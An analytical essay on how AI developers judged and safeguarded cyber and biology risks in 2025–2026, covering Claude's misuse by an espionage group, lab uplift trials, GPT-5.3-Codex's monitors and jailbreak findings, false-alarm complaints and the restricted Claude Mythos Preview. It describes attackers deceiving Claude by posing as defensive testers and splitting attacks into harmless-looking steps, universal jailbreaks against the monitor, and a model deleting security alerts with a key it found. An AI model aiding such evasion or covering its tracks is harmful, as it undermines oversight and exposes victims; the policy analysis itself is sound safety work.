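Free hacking tools are a poor substitute for a model that can operate them. A network scanner produces a long list of results, and somebody has to read it, decide what to try next and adapt the attack when it fails. Before 2025 this work needed skilled people, who are scarce. Good free tools make a model that can do this work more useful to an attacker. Without Claude, the attacker would still need skilled people or another AI model to do it.

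A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose a model does a share s of the labour that an attack used to take, and checking its mistakes adds a share v of the original labour. The same team can then handle this many times as many targets:

1 ÷ (1 − s + v)

| Share of labour the model does | No extra checking | Checking adds 10% | Checking adds 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.7 | 1.25 |
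| 80% | 5 | 3.3 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

Anthropic's estimate, taken at face value, would put the espionage group in the lower two rows of the table. The estimate may overstate how much human work Claude replaced, because Claude probably did many searches that a human team would have skipped. The number of successful attacks also grows more slowly than the number attempted if the model is worse than the people it replaces. Still, the table shows that a model can multiply the work a team does without contributing any new techniques, and that reliability matters nearly as much as automation.

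It is harder to say whether Claude in particular added much. The espionage group had money and could have used other models, yet it took the trouble to deceive Claude, which suggests that Claude was better or more convenient than the alternatives. But Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, so it cannot know whether the group would have done nearly as well with something else.

By September 2026, Anthropic had found the espionage group's way of working in every class of attacker it investigated, down to individuals. In one campaign, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from the systems of over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's study of a year of such cases, questioned the old assumption that an attacker's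 technical sophistication is a good measure of the risk. Anthropic concluded that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-backed groups and individuals.

The spread of these methods also gives the argument from existing tools some new support. Anyone can now download software, such as PentAGI, that organises AI agents into an attack much as the espionage group did. The software still needs a capable model, so a developer's safeguards are useful as long as the freely available models are clearly worse than the developer's own. They become less useful as that gap closes, so the argument is stronger for an average model than for the most capable one.

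### The same argument in biology

Much of the knowledge needed to make a pathogen is public as well. Scientists publish genetic sequences and laboratory methods, and textbooks explain the basic techniques. If public tools make a hacking model less worrying, public information should make a biology model less worrying too. The evidence is better in biology, where researchers have used control groups to test whether a model adds to what is already public.

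Zhang and colleagues found that, on tasks done at a computer, people using models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours, so the control group had time to search. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information out of the models despite their safeguards. This suggests that models add a good deal to what is already public, at least for work done at a computer.

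The laboratory results are much weaker. In the eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI completed the core tasks no more often than novices without it. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The group with AI could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 with safety classifiers switched off.

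AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, though chance could explain the gap. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on that task, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, and people who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less.

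An earlier pilot study had only ten participants. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials of this kind, lists the pilot's result as a trend in favour of AI from too small a sample. The larger trial's designers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

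The results surprised specialists. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome. The forecasts that Hong and colleagues cite were success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. One of the trial's authors wrote in a post for METR (2026) that several people had since lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat.

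Researchers disagree about why AI helped so little. The usual explanation is that novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the participants' conversations with the models and found that frequent wrong advice, for example about which pieces of DNA to use, was another cause. Models from 2026 were more accurate. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argued that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

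If bad advice was the main obstacle, the trial's result may be out of date. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed, but cites work showing that current models can accurately guide someone through recovering a live virus from commercially bought DNA. People must still be able to follow that guidance, and only another laboratory trial would show how often they can. The earlier trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find.

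A cyber trial could follow the same design. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving hacking tasks to people at a known level of skill, such as technically minded non-experts, and testing whether a model lets them perform as well as people one level up. If it doesn't, the developer has evidence that the model gives that kind of attacker little extra help. The template explains how to argue from such results but does not report any. Anthropic's cyber tests of Claude Opus 4 included no such trial.

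The evidence on cyber comes from real operations with victims, but there was no control group to show what the attackers would have achieved without Claude. Biology studies do have control groups, and the one large laboratory trial found little benefit from the models that were available when developers switched on their precautions. If anything, the argument from existing tools was better supported in biology, where developers gave it less weight.

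### Whether the misuse record should have reversed the order

By the end of 2025, Anthropic had described criminals and spies using its models to break into organisations, but no AI company had publicly disclosed anything similar for biological weapons. Anthropic believes the five biology cases it published in September 2026, including the virologists' platform and the bird flu research, were the first from any company. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim they meant harm. It described the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers were using its models for dual-use work, not as a sign of imminent attacks.

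A critic could conclude that developers had their priorities backwards, since they guarded against a biological danger nobody had seen but waited to act on cyberattacks that were already happening. The usual reply is that capability thresholds are about catastrophes, and that frequent small attacks are poor evidence about rare, huge ones. Neither of the 2025 operations came close to OpenAI's bar for severe harm. Anthropic's policy entry on cyber concerned sophisticated and destructive attacks, not the theft of secrets.

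The reply is right that a clean record in biology proves little. Even if the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack were 50% a year, there would be about a one-in-eight chance of three years passing without one. In the earlier rough calculation, an added pandemic risk of only 1 in 280 a year was enough to match $50 billion a year in extra cybercrime. Ruling out a risk that small with 95% confidence would take more than 800 years without an attack. Developers therefore had to decide about biology without a useful record of misuse.

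Developers also could not wait for better experiments. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a four-person team for more than a year, during which developers released four new frontier models. The METR post argued that companies should build safeguards before trials show an urgent need for them, because safeguards take months to develop and improve with use. It accepted that a company might run a somewhat higher risk for a few months between trials if the company could still tighten its safeguards and misuse was unlikely. From August 2025, developers could no longer assume that cyber misuse was unlikely.

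The argument that only catastrophic harm counts is also less convincing as a defence of how developers treated cyber risk. OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's stated concerns about Claude Opus 4 both covered a rise in ordinary attacks, so neither company can dismiss the extortion campaign as the wrong kind of harm without disregarding some of the risks it had said it was watching for.

The misuse record is therefore a good reason to have added cyber safeguards sooner, but not to have had weaker biological ones. A few break-ins did not make the worst possible cyberattack more severe, so they did not change how the two risks rank by severity. They did raise p, the chance that a model is dangerous, for more ordinary harms. After August 2025, the main uncertainties were how much damage the extra attacks would do and how much of it safeguards could prevent without hindering network defenders.

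## GPT-5.3-Codex and the difficulty of refusing security work

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cyber. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out. It had given nearly the same reason in July 2025 for treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology.

Sam Altman was less guarded, calling GPT-5.3-Codex OpenAI's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*). The test results support only the weaker claim that it might have reached that level.

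### How little separated the two models

GPT-5.2-Codex had failed one of OpenAI's three required tests in December, the consistency test CVE-Bench. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% |
| All 15 cyber ranges | 8 (53%) | 12 (80%) |
| The 11 older ranges | 8 | 10 |
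| The 4 new ranges | 0 | 2 |

The three-point rise on CVE-Bench, which could easily be luck, removed the obstacle that had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High.

GPT-5.3-Codex improved more clearly on the cyber ranges, but half of the improvement came from scenarios that OpenAI had just added. On the 11 older ranges, GPT-5.3-Codex completed ten and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had completed nine. GPT-5.2-Codex had completed one range that GPT-5.3-Codex failed, but OpenAI had since patched an unintended weakness in that range.

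How GPT-5.3-Codex solved some of the ranges is better evidence than how many it solved. In one, a server was running an altered program. Earlier models had succeeded only when testers gave them the exact memory addresses for the attack. GPT-5.3-Codex found a copy of the program on the network, worked out its flaw and broke into the server without help. In another, it set off too many alarms, found a key in a log file and used it to delete the alerts, a route the testers had not planned for. Once OpenAI closed that route, the model could no longer complete the scenario. That failure matters because OpenAI's threshold for automating whole operations concerns reasonably well-defended targets.

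Irregular found less of a change in its outside tests. The table gives average success rates.

| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2-Thinking | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 68% | 100% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 75% | 80% | 72% |
| Evading detection | 52% | 53% | 53% |

GPT-5.3-Codex was better than GPT-5.2-Codex at network attacks, slightly worse at finding and exploiting flaws, and no better than GPT-5.2-Thinking at anything. It solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan a multi-stage attack, keep to the constraints and recover when something goes wrong.

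These comparisons are rough, because Irregular ran the older models with different software. Irregular's figures for GPT-5.2-Codex had also fallen since December, from 79% to 68% on network attacks, possibly because it used a different selection of challenges. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little.

Results on OpenAI's cyber ranges suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex might be able to automate whole operations, while results on CyScenarioBench suggested that it could not. Under a rule-out standard, conflicting results lead to safeguards, so OpenAI's February decision to treat the model as High was reasonable. Any threshold will separate some models that are nearly alike, and in December OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High even though the evidence on that model was mixed too.

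### The same request with and without permission

Many companies pay security specialists to attack their systems and report what they find. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) explains that researchers may try to break into a server to learn what an attacker could do with a flaw. Criminals use the same methods, so restrictions on a general-purpose model can also block legitimate tests.

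Suppose a technician asks a model whether the company's web server has a flaw that the software's maker patched last month. The model connects to the server, reads the version number that the software sends to every visitor, and compares it with the list of affected versions. If the version is affected, the technician installs the patch.

An outsider who sent the same request would get the same answer and learn that the server was open to attack. The check itself is harmless, but it is legitimate only if the server's owner agreed to it. Neither the server's address nor its version number shows whether the owner agreed.

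The problem gets harder at the next step. Version numbers can mislead because some suppliers fix a flaw without changing the number. A careful tester may therefore want to try the attack, which requires working attack code.

Even when a user claims to own the code, the request may not reveal whether the purpose is defense or attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer fixing a product or from someone who wants to attack it. The model could ask for proof of permission, but users can lie, as the espionage group did when it told Claude it was doing defensive tests.

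A developer could ask users to prove that they control a server, for instance by placing a particular file on it. Companies that issue security certificates for websites already do this. But the check would not help with a program the user has copied to a private computer, and an intruder who controlled the server could pass it.

A better classifier cannot solve the problem if its only input is the request. If 1,000 people send the same words and ten of them are attackers, the classifier must treat all 1,000 alike. An identity check adds information about the sender. The table uses invented figures, in which 90% of honest users and 20% of attackers pass the check.

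| Policy | Honest users helped | Attackers helped |
|---|---|---|
| Help everyone | 990 | 10 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Help those who pass an identity check | 891 | 2 |

An account's history can also help reveal a user's intentions. One version check shows almost nothing about them, but a developer can learn a good deal if the user checks servers at 500 unrelated companies and then asks about stealing passwords.

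### The safeguards that came with the High rating

OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.2-Codex to refuse clearly harmful requests. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it added safeguards that rely more on who is asking and what else they have done. It divided cyber requests into three classes.

| Class | Examples | Treatment in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk dual use | Education and ordinary security work | Allowed |
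| High-risk dual use | Complex attack techniques, automated searches for flaws, large-scale scanning | Available to logged-in users by default, with monitoring and identity checks for frequent users |
| Harmful actions | Working malware, stealing passwords or data, damaging other people's systems | Prohibited for everyone |

The system card is inconsistent about dual-use requests, describing the model in one passage as trained to complete them and in another as leaving out the riskier details. Either way, OpenAI did not require most customers to prove who they were before using the model's advanced cyber skills.

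A fast classifier first picked out conversations about cybersecurity. A slower model then sorted these into the three classes. OpenAI also kept a record of warning signs for each account and sent some cases to human experts. It could then warn users, restrict their access or ban them.

When the monitors detected suspicious activity, OpenAI could reroute the request to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes as less capable in cyber. Rerouting is gentler than refusal because an honest user still gets an answer. But if the fallback was the GPT-5.2-Thinking model that Irregular tested, attackers may have lost little capability, since that model did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in all three of Irregular's categories. GPT-5.3-Codex did better on OpenAI's own cyber ranges, completing ten of the 11 older ranges, compared with seven for GPT-5.2-Thinking.

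Users who often did high-risk work could keep their access by verifying their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber scheme. Companies could apply for whole teams, and some researchers could ask for more permissive models. Approved users still needed permission for their tests. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits for defensive work. Goldman reported that the company delayed full API access, which would have let customers automate their use of the model at scale.

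Testers found many ways past the monitor. In one exercise, they spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six that worked on all six sample requests. In another, they spent 2,151 hours looking for harmful or high-risk content that the monitor failed to catch, and experts confirmed 132 cases.

The UK government's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex. With up to 200 attempts per request, the jailbreak succeeded on 77.8% of a set of prohibited requests. OpenAI released the model anyway, reasoning that jailbreaks were hard to find and that account monitoring could still catch people who used them.

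OpenAI designed these safeguards mainly to stop sustained campaigns by capable attackers, rather than phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware, which its rules still prohibited. Monitoring is more useful against long campaigns because they leave more evidence than a single request. But the Preparedness Framework also cites a large increase in existing kinds of attack as a reason for the High threshold.

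### The dispute over internal use

The framework also called for safeguards against a High cyber model misbehaving during large-scale internal use. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them and might therefore have broken California's frontier AI law. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed this and was confident it had complied.

OpenAI said that its framework was badly worded, and that it had meant to require the internal safeguards only for models that combined High cyber skills with long-range autonomy, the ability to work towards a goal for a long time without supervision. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no robust test for it and was relying on indirect ones.

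Whatever the legal answer, OpenAI used two standards of evidence for the same model. It added safeguards against misuse because it could not rule out that the model had High capability, but it did not apply the full internal safeguards because it had no evidence of autonomy. It monitored internal use only retrospectively, and accepted that this would be inadequate if the full safeguards were required.

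### Why blocking could be narrower in biology

In biology, developers could refuse a narrower range of requests. Anthropic's first ASL-3 classifiers covered only biological weapons, and OpenAI refused weapons work but allowed general science. Few customers need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, and those who do often work for a university or company that can vouch for them.

OpenAI's high-risk cyber class covers much of what security professionals do every day. OpenAI lists penetration testing, studying malware, evading detection systems to test them, and cryptographic research among the uses for trusted access. Programmers outside security also handle passwords, access keys and network permissions, so a filter for cyber topics will examine a lot of ordinary software work.

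Biology has the same problem to a lesser degree, and OpenAI runs a trusted access scheme there too, partly to avoid "broad restrictions that may unnecessarily impede legitimate research". This difference in degree led OpenAI to opposite defaults. It withheld detailed help with riskier biology unless a researcher had applied and passed vetting, but allowed access for high-risk cyber work until a user's activity triggered a check.

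### False alarms and complaints

OpenAI set its monitors to catch as much dangerous activity as possible and accepted that they would sometimes stop harmless work. It tested the slower monitor on difficult examples, including earlier jailbreaks and borderline cases.

| | User requests | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous items flagged | 77.8% | 88.8% |
| Share of flags that were correct | 37.1% | 24.1% |
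| Harmless items flagged for every 100 dangerous ones in the test | About 132 | About 280 |

The last row follows from the other two. For every 100 dangerous requests, the monitor flagged about 78. If those made up 37.1% of all its flags, it must have raised about 210 flags, about 132 of them wrongly. The proportions would be different in ordinary use, because most traffic is neither borderline nor a jailbreak.

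These figures also leave out one kind of false alarm. OpenAI counted a flag as correct if the content was high-risk or harmful, whatever the user's purpose. A professional with a client's permission to scan a large network could therefore trigger a flag that counted as correct, so even a monitor with perfect scores would inconvenience this person.

OpenAI expected the safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no percentage. Even if it were only 0.5%, 5,000 of every million users would run into the checks.

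Complaints began within days. In *Ask HN* (2026), a paying user of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, described a sudden drop in speed on 12 February and posted a log showing that GPT-5.2 had answered. The user later wrote that the problem had returned despite identity verification. In the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user accused the company of "locking people out" with false cyber alarms. A software bug may have caused some of the early cases.

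The complaints continued after the launch. Vaughan explained in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (April 2026) that repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute everything an account sent. In *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (August 2026), Vaughan listed six reports of false alarms posted on the programming site GitHub. The triggers included the words "token", "secrets" and "sync", which are all common in ordinary programming.

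These reports show that false alarms continued for months, but not how common they were. People rarely post when a tool works normally. But some users may not have noticed the rerouting, because at first only a test version of one Codex program displayed a notice.

By November, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warned that suspicious activity could cause a whole organisation to temporarily lose access to the company's models through its programming interface if the organisation had not given each user a separate identifier. Customers could appeal if they needed access back before a seven-day period ended. Even a few days without access could be a serious loss for a security company in the middle of an investigation.

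### Whether hard refusals justified waiting

The difficulty of refusing security work is a good reason not to block all of it, but a much weaker reason to rate a model below High, because the safeguards for a High model don't have to consist mainly of refusals. OpenAI showed this in February, when it kept advanced cyber skills available by default and added monitoring, account enforcement and identity checks.

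The break-even rule shows why lighter safeguards can be worthwhile when blocking is not. In this invented example, the expected loss from a dangerous, unprotected model is 10.

| Safeguards | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and identity checks | 0.5 | 0.4 | 12.5% |
| Monitoring, identity checks and broad blocking | 4 | 0.8 | 50% |

Broad blocking prevents twice as much harm as the lighter safeguards but costs eight times as much. Adding it to them costs another 3.5 and prevents another 40% of the loss, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above 87.5%. Between 12.5% and 87.5%, a developer does best to use the lighter safeguards alone. On these numbers, the difficulty of refusing security work would justify doing nothing only if the chance of danger were below 12.5%.

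The real figures could be less favourable. OpenAI acknowledged that criminals might pass its identity checks or return under new names after a ban. They might also split an attack into steps that each look low-risk, as the espionage group did with Claude. False alarms give human reviewers more work, which can delay the discovery of real attackers. If attackers could easily avoid the lighter safeguards, those safeguards would prevent a smaller share of the loss and the break-even probability would rise.

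Monitoring also has to work quickly. An account ban can interrupt a campaign that lasts weeks, but it cannot recover data that a thief copied in the first hour. The problem is more serious in biology, because a ban cannot take back instructions that someone has already saved. This is a reason to block more in biology and rely more on monitoring in cyber, but it does not justify leaving cyber unmonitored.

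A better defence of OpenAI's 2025 verdicts is that these safeguards took time to build. Outside testers were working on the monitor in December, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex, and continued into January, so the monitor existed but was probably not ready for general use. OpenAI could have delayed the model, limited it to verified users or released it with an imperfect monitor. Those options had drawbacks, but none depended on teaching a model to recognise whether a user had permission.

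The industry has not treated defensive value as a reason for inaction either. The Frontier Model Forum wrote on 13 February that companies managing cyber risk must weigh the benefits to defenders, alongside assessing capabilities and choosing adequate safeguards. It did not suggest that the benefits made those steps unnecessary.

OpenAI later showed that it could restrict cyber work by default when it thought the danger was great enough. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that only a small group of testers could at first use its new model, Astra, for advanced security work. The company expected the checks to cause more friction than it wanted in the long run, and accepted that they could slow or stop legitimate defensive work. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that ordinary users could use Astra to review their code for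 security but not to create working attacks.

OpenAI also made more use of what it knew about each user. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes a model that refuses a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. Two people can therefore send the same request and get different responses. The model still cannot verify that a user has permission, but its response no longer has to depend on the request alone.

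For approved users, OpenAI instead trained special models that refuse less. It now calls its trusted access scheme Daybreak. According to Shao, the Blue tier covers defensive tasks such as reviewing code and studying malware, while the Red tier also covers simulated attacks. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion for subsidised access, training and support, which should help defenders who could not otherwise afford the tools.

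OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, from November, introduced a model trained to stay within the limits a researcher sets for a test. This training reduces the risk that an honest user's test will reach someone else's system. OpenAI still has to vet the user, because the training does not establish whether the user had the right to set those limits.

### Coding as a business

A more cynical explanation for the delay is that cyber safeguards threatened one of OpenAI's main products. Models that write code well also tend to be good at finding flaws in it. Filters for cyber topics can interrupt the programmers who pay for the service, and they affect far more customers than biological filters do.

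There is good evidence that coding mattered to OpenAI's business. Goldman described GPT-5.3-Codex as the company's attempt to pull ahead in one of the industry's most closely watched races. Digital Watch's *Codex growth prompts OpenAI to expand access* reported that use of Codex rose by 60% after the model's release, and that the new Codex Mac app passed a million downloads in just over a week. An earlier High rating could also have delayed a release.

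The claim that these interests influenced the 2025 verdicts is only an inference. No public document shows OpenAI's advisory group discussing revenue or adjusting a pass mark to protect a release. The February decision is also evidence against a simple version of the theory, since OpenAI applied the High safeguards to the model that was meant to put it ahead of its coding rivals, and withheld some commercial access to it.

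Codex's growth suggests that the safeguards did not drive most customers away, though Codex might have grown faster without them. If OpenAI feared in 2025 that cyber safeguards would ruin the product, that fear was probably exaggerated.

Commercial interests can also favour a High rating, because it advertises a model's skill and developers can sell restricted access as a product. Shao reported that OpenAI saw security as an important way to win more business customers, had hired a chief revenue officer from the security software industry, and was releasing its fourth security model of the year. The research company Gartner expected worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity to reach $51.3 billion in 2026, almost double the previous year's total. Since commercial interests could explain either a High rating or a lower one, they are weak evidence for what caused a particular rating.

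The commercial explanation fits the contrast between the two fields, because broad cyber filters would affect many more paying customers than narrow biological ones. A more respectable explanation, concern for users, fits it too. Some of those customers do useful work, and a responsible developer should consider the harm of obstructing it when designing safeguards. Both motives would have favoured lighter restrictions, so OpenAI's decisions alone cannot show which one guided it.

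## Claude Mythos Preview and the models since

On 7 April 2026, two months after OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. The model could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write code to exploit them, with little human help. Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, and only for security work. Earlier, when Claude Opus 4 had worrying results in biology tests, Anthropic added classifiers and released the model.

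### What the tests found

Most of Anthropic's existing cyber tests were too easy for Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran 35 Cybench challenges ten times each, and the model solved them every time. A year earlier, Claude Opus 4 had solved 22 of 39 with up to 30 attempts at each. Anthropic therefore relied more on tests that use real software.

The CyberGym scores below come from Anthropic's system card for the model. The other results come from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a report by the company's own researchers.

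| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws from a short description (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% |
| Working attacks built from Firefox flaws | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 attempts |
| Open-source programs taken over completely | 0 | 10 |

The Firefox test was easier than attacking a real browser. Testers gave the model crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 had already found, and left out the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. Nearly every success used the same two flaws, which Mozilla had patched by then. But Mythos Preview beat the earlier models even when testers removed those two flaws. In separate work, it wrote a browser attack that linked four flaws and escaped the sandboxes of the browser and the operating system.

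Outside testers found a similar jump. In one group's tests, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours and that no other frontier model had finished. Nobody was defending the network, as in OpenAI's cyber ranges. The testers concluded that the model could attack small, weakly secured company networks by itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges and a significant improvement on attacks with many steps in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Epoch AI compared scores on about fifteen cyber benchmarks and called the model a major advance in writing exploits.

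Anthropic also had some evidence about beginners, which its tests of Claude Opus 4 had lacked. Engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a way to run their own code on someone else's machine, and had a complete, working attack by morning. These are anecdotes with no control group, but it is hard to believe the same engineers could have done this overnight with a search engine.

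### A decision outside the policy

Anthropic held the model back largely because of these results. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into small footholds and then combine those footholds into a complete attack.

Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that its decision not to sell the model to the public "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy required the company to assess catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned models and automated research, and Anthropic judged the risk to be low in all four areas.

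The system card also shows that Anthropic still used different standards of evidence in the two fields. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic wrote that it was "hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold", but applied its strongest classifiers anyway. In cyber, it acted on evidence close to proof, since the model had already broken into real software.

The evidence of biological risk was much weaker. In one trial, people with biology doctorates used the model to plan a catastrophic attack, and every plan had critical shortcomings. Anthropic thought the risk from new kinds of biological weapon would stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

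The 2023 version of the policy might well have required the restriction. Its test for releasing a dangerous model covered help with catastrophic cyberattacks, and Mythos Preview would probably have failed it, but Anthropic had dropped the test in October 2024.

Acting outside the policy let Anthropic respond to a danger that its thresholds did not cover. Five days before the announcement, it had amended the policy to make clear that it could pause development or deployment even when no rule required it to. Anthropic presented the amendment as a clarification that readers had asked for, and did not connect it with Mythos Preview.

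The disadvantage is that nobody outside the company can tell what would trigger such a decision again, or what evidence would be enough to end it. Anthropic could have released the model to everyone in April without breaking any rule in its policy on catastrophic risk.

### Who received the model, and why

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners. Seven were large technology companies: Google, Microsoft, Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom and Amazon Web Services. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and the other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

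By June, these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

Anthropic gave defenders access first because it expected other developers, some of them perhaps less careful, to have equally capable models soon. Carlini and colleagues thought that such models would eventually help defenders more than attackers, as earlier automated tools for finding flaws had, but that attackers might gain more in the short term if AI companies released the models carelessly. Anthropic intended the early access to let defenders repair the most important systems before that happened.

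In 2026, Anthropic cited defensive uses as a reason to give the model only to defenders, whereas in 2025 it had cited them as a reason it might not need stricter protections for cyber. The later conclusion fits the evidence better, because a tool available to both sides helps attackers when repairs are slow. When Anthropic announced the model, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the possible flaws the model had found.

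Another, more practical reason was that Anthropic did not yet have cyber safeguards it trusted on a model this capable. It planned to try new ones first on a less dangerous Claude Opus model.

In the meantime, Anthropic used probes, a kind of classifier, to watch for three levels of cyber misuse. The most serious was work with almost no innocent purpose, such as building computer worms, followed by work like writing exploits and then work like finding flaws. For Glasswing partners, the probes monitored the model but blocked nothing, since blocking exploits would have defeated the purpose of the programme. The biological classifiers still restricted partners by default, with exemptions only for approved users.

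### What version 3 of the policy changed

Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, the day the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund called this version the policy's most significant update so far.

In the old policy, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. In the new one, it separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and promises regular public reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic said it made the change because governments had been slow to act, it could not meet some of the highest requirements by itself, and thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it had expected.

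Its main example of ambiguity was biology. Claude models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the question either, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

The table compares the thresholds in version 2.2 with those in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and in version 3.4, from July.

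| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help for people with basic training | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Chemical or biological weapons | Chemical or biological weapons |
| Help for stronger groups | State weapons programmes | Expert-backed teams seeking harm far beyond COVID-19 | A model that can replace scarce specialists, with harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
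| Cyber | No threshold, but continuing assessment | No threshold | No threshold |

Biology therefore kept two thresholds, and Anthropic revised the higher one in May. It lowered the amount of harm required to meet the threshold but was more specific about what the model must be able to do. Anthropic also promised to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for known chemical and biological weapons, whatever other companies do.

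Anthropic's four policy revisions after February added nothing on cyber. The policy's list of changes does not mention cyber for any of them, although three came out after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026, no longer promises continuing assessment. It requires Anthropic to publish a new analysis for a more capable model only if that model goes beyond those already assessed for chemical and biological weapons, misalignment or automated research.

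Anthropic did not explain the omission. Part of the reason may be that the policy's definition of catastrophe covers existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and no past cyberattack has come close to either. Anthropic uses a different document for legal purposes. Its bar is much lower, almost the same as OpenAI's, and NotPetya would have passed it.

Anthropic's threshold for known chemical or biological weapons may also cover cyber risk indirectly. Once a model crosses it, Anthropic recommends a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause "catastrophic harm", which, read literally, includes harm from cyberattacks. But a model that was exceptional at hacking and poor at biology would never cross this threshold, so it is a weak substitute for a cyber threshold.

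Anthropic's voluntary goals had the same emphasis. In February it set a goal of finding ways around its own classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that Anthropic limited this goal to classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, and met it in October.

### One model in two versions

In June, Anthropic began selling a model of this class to the public. It released the next one in two versions, which it said share the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5 went to selected Glasswing partners, and Claude Fable 5, which has more safeguards, went to ordinary subscribers. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, noted Anthropic's warning that the safeguards were imperfect and might interfere with harmless work.

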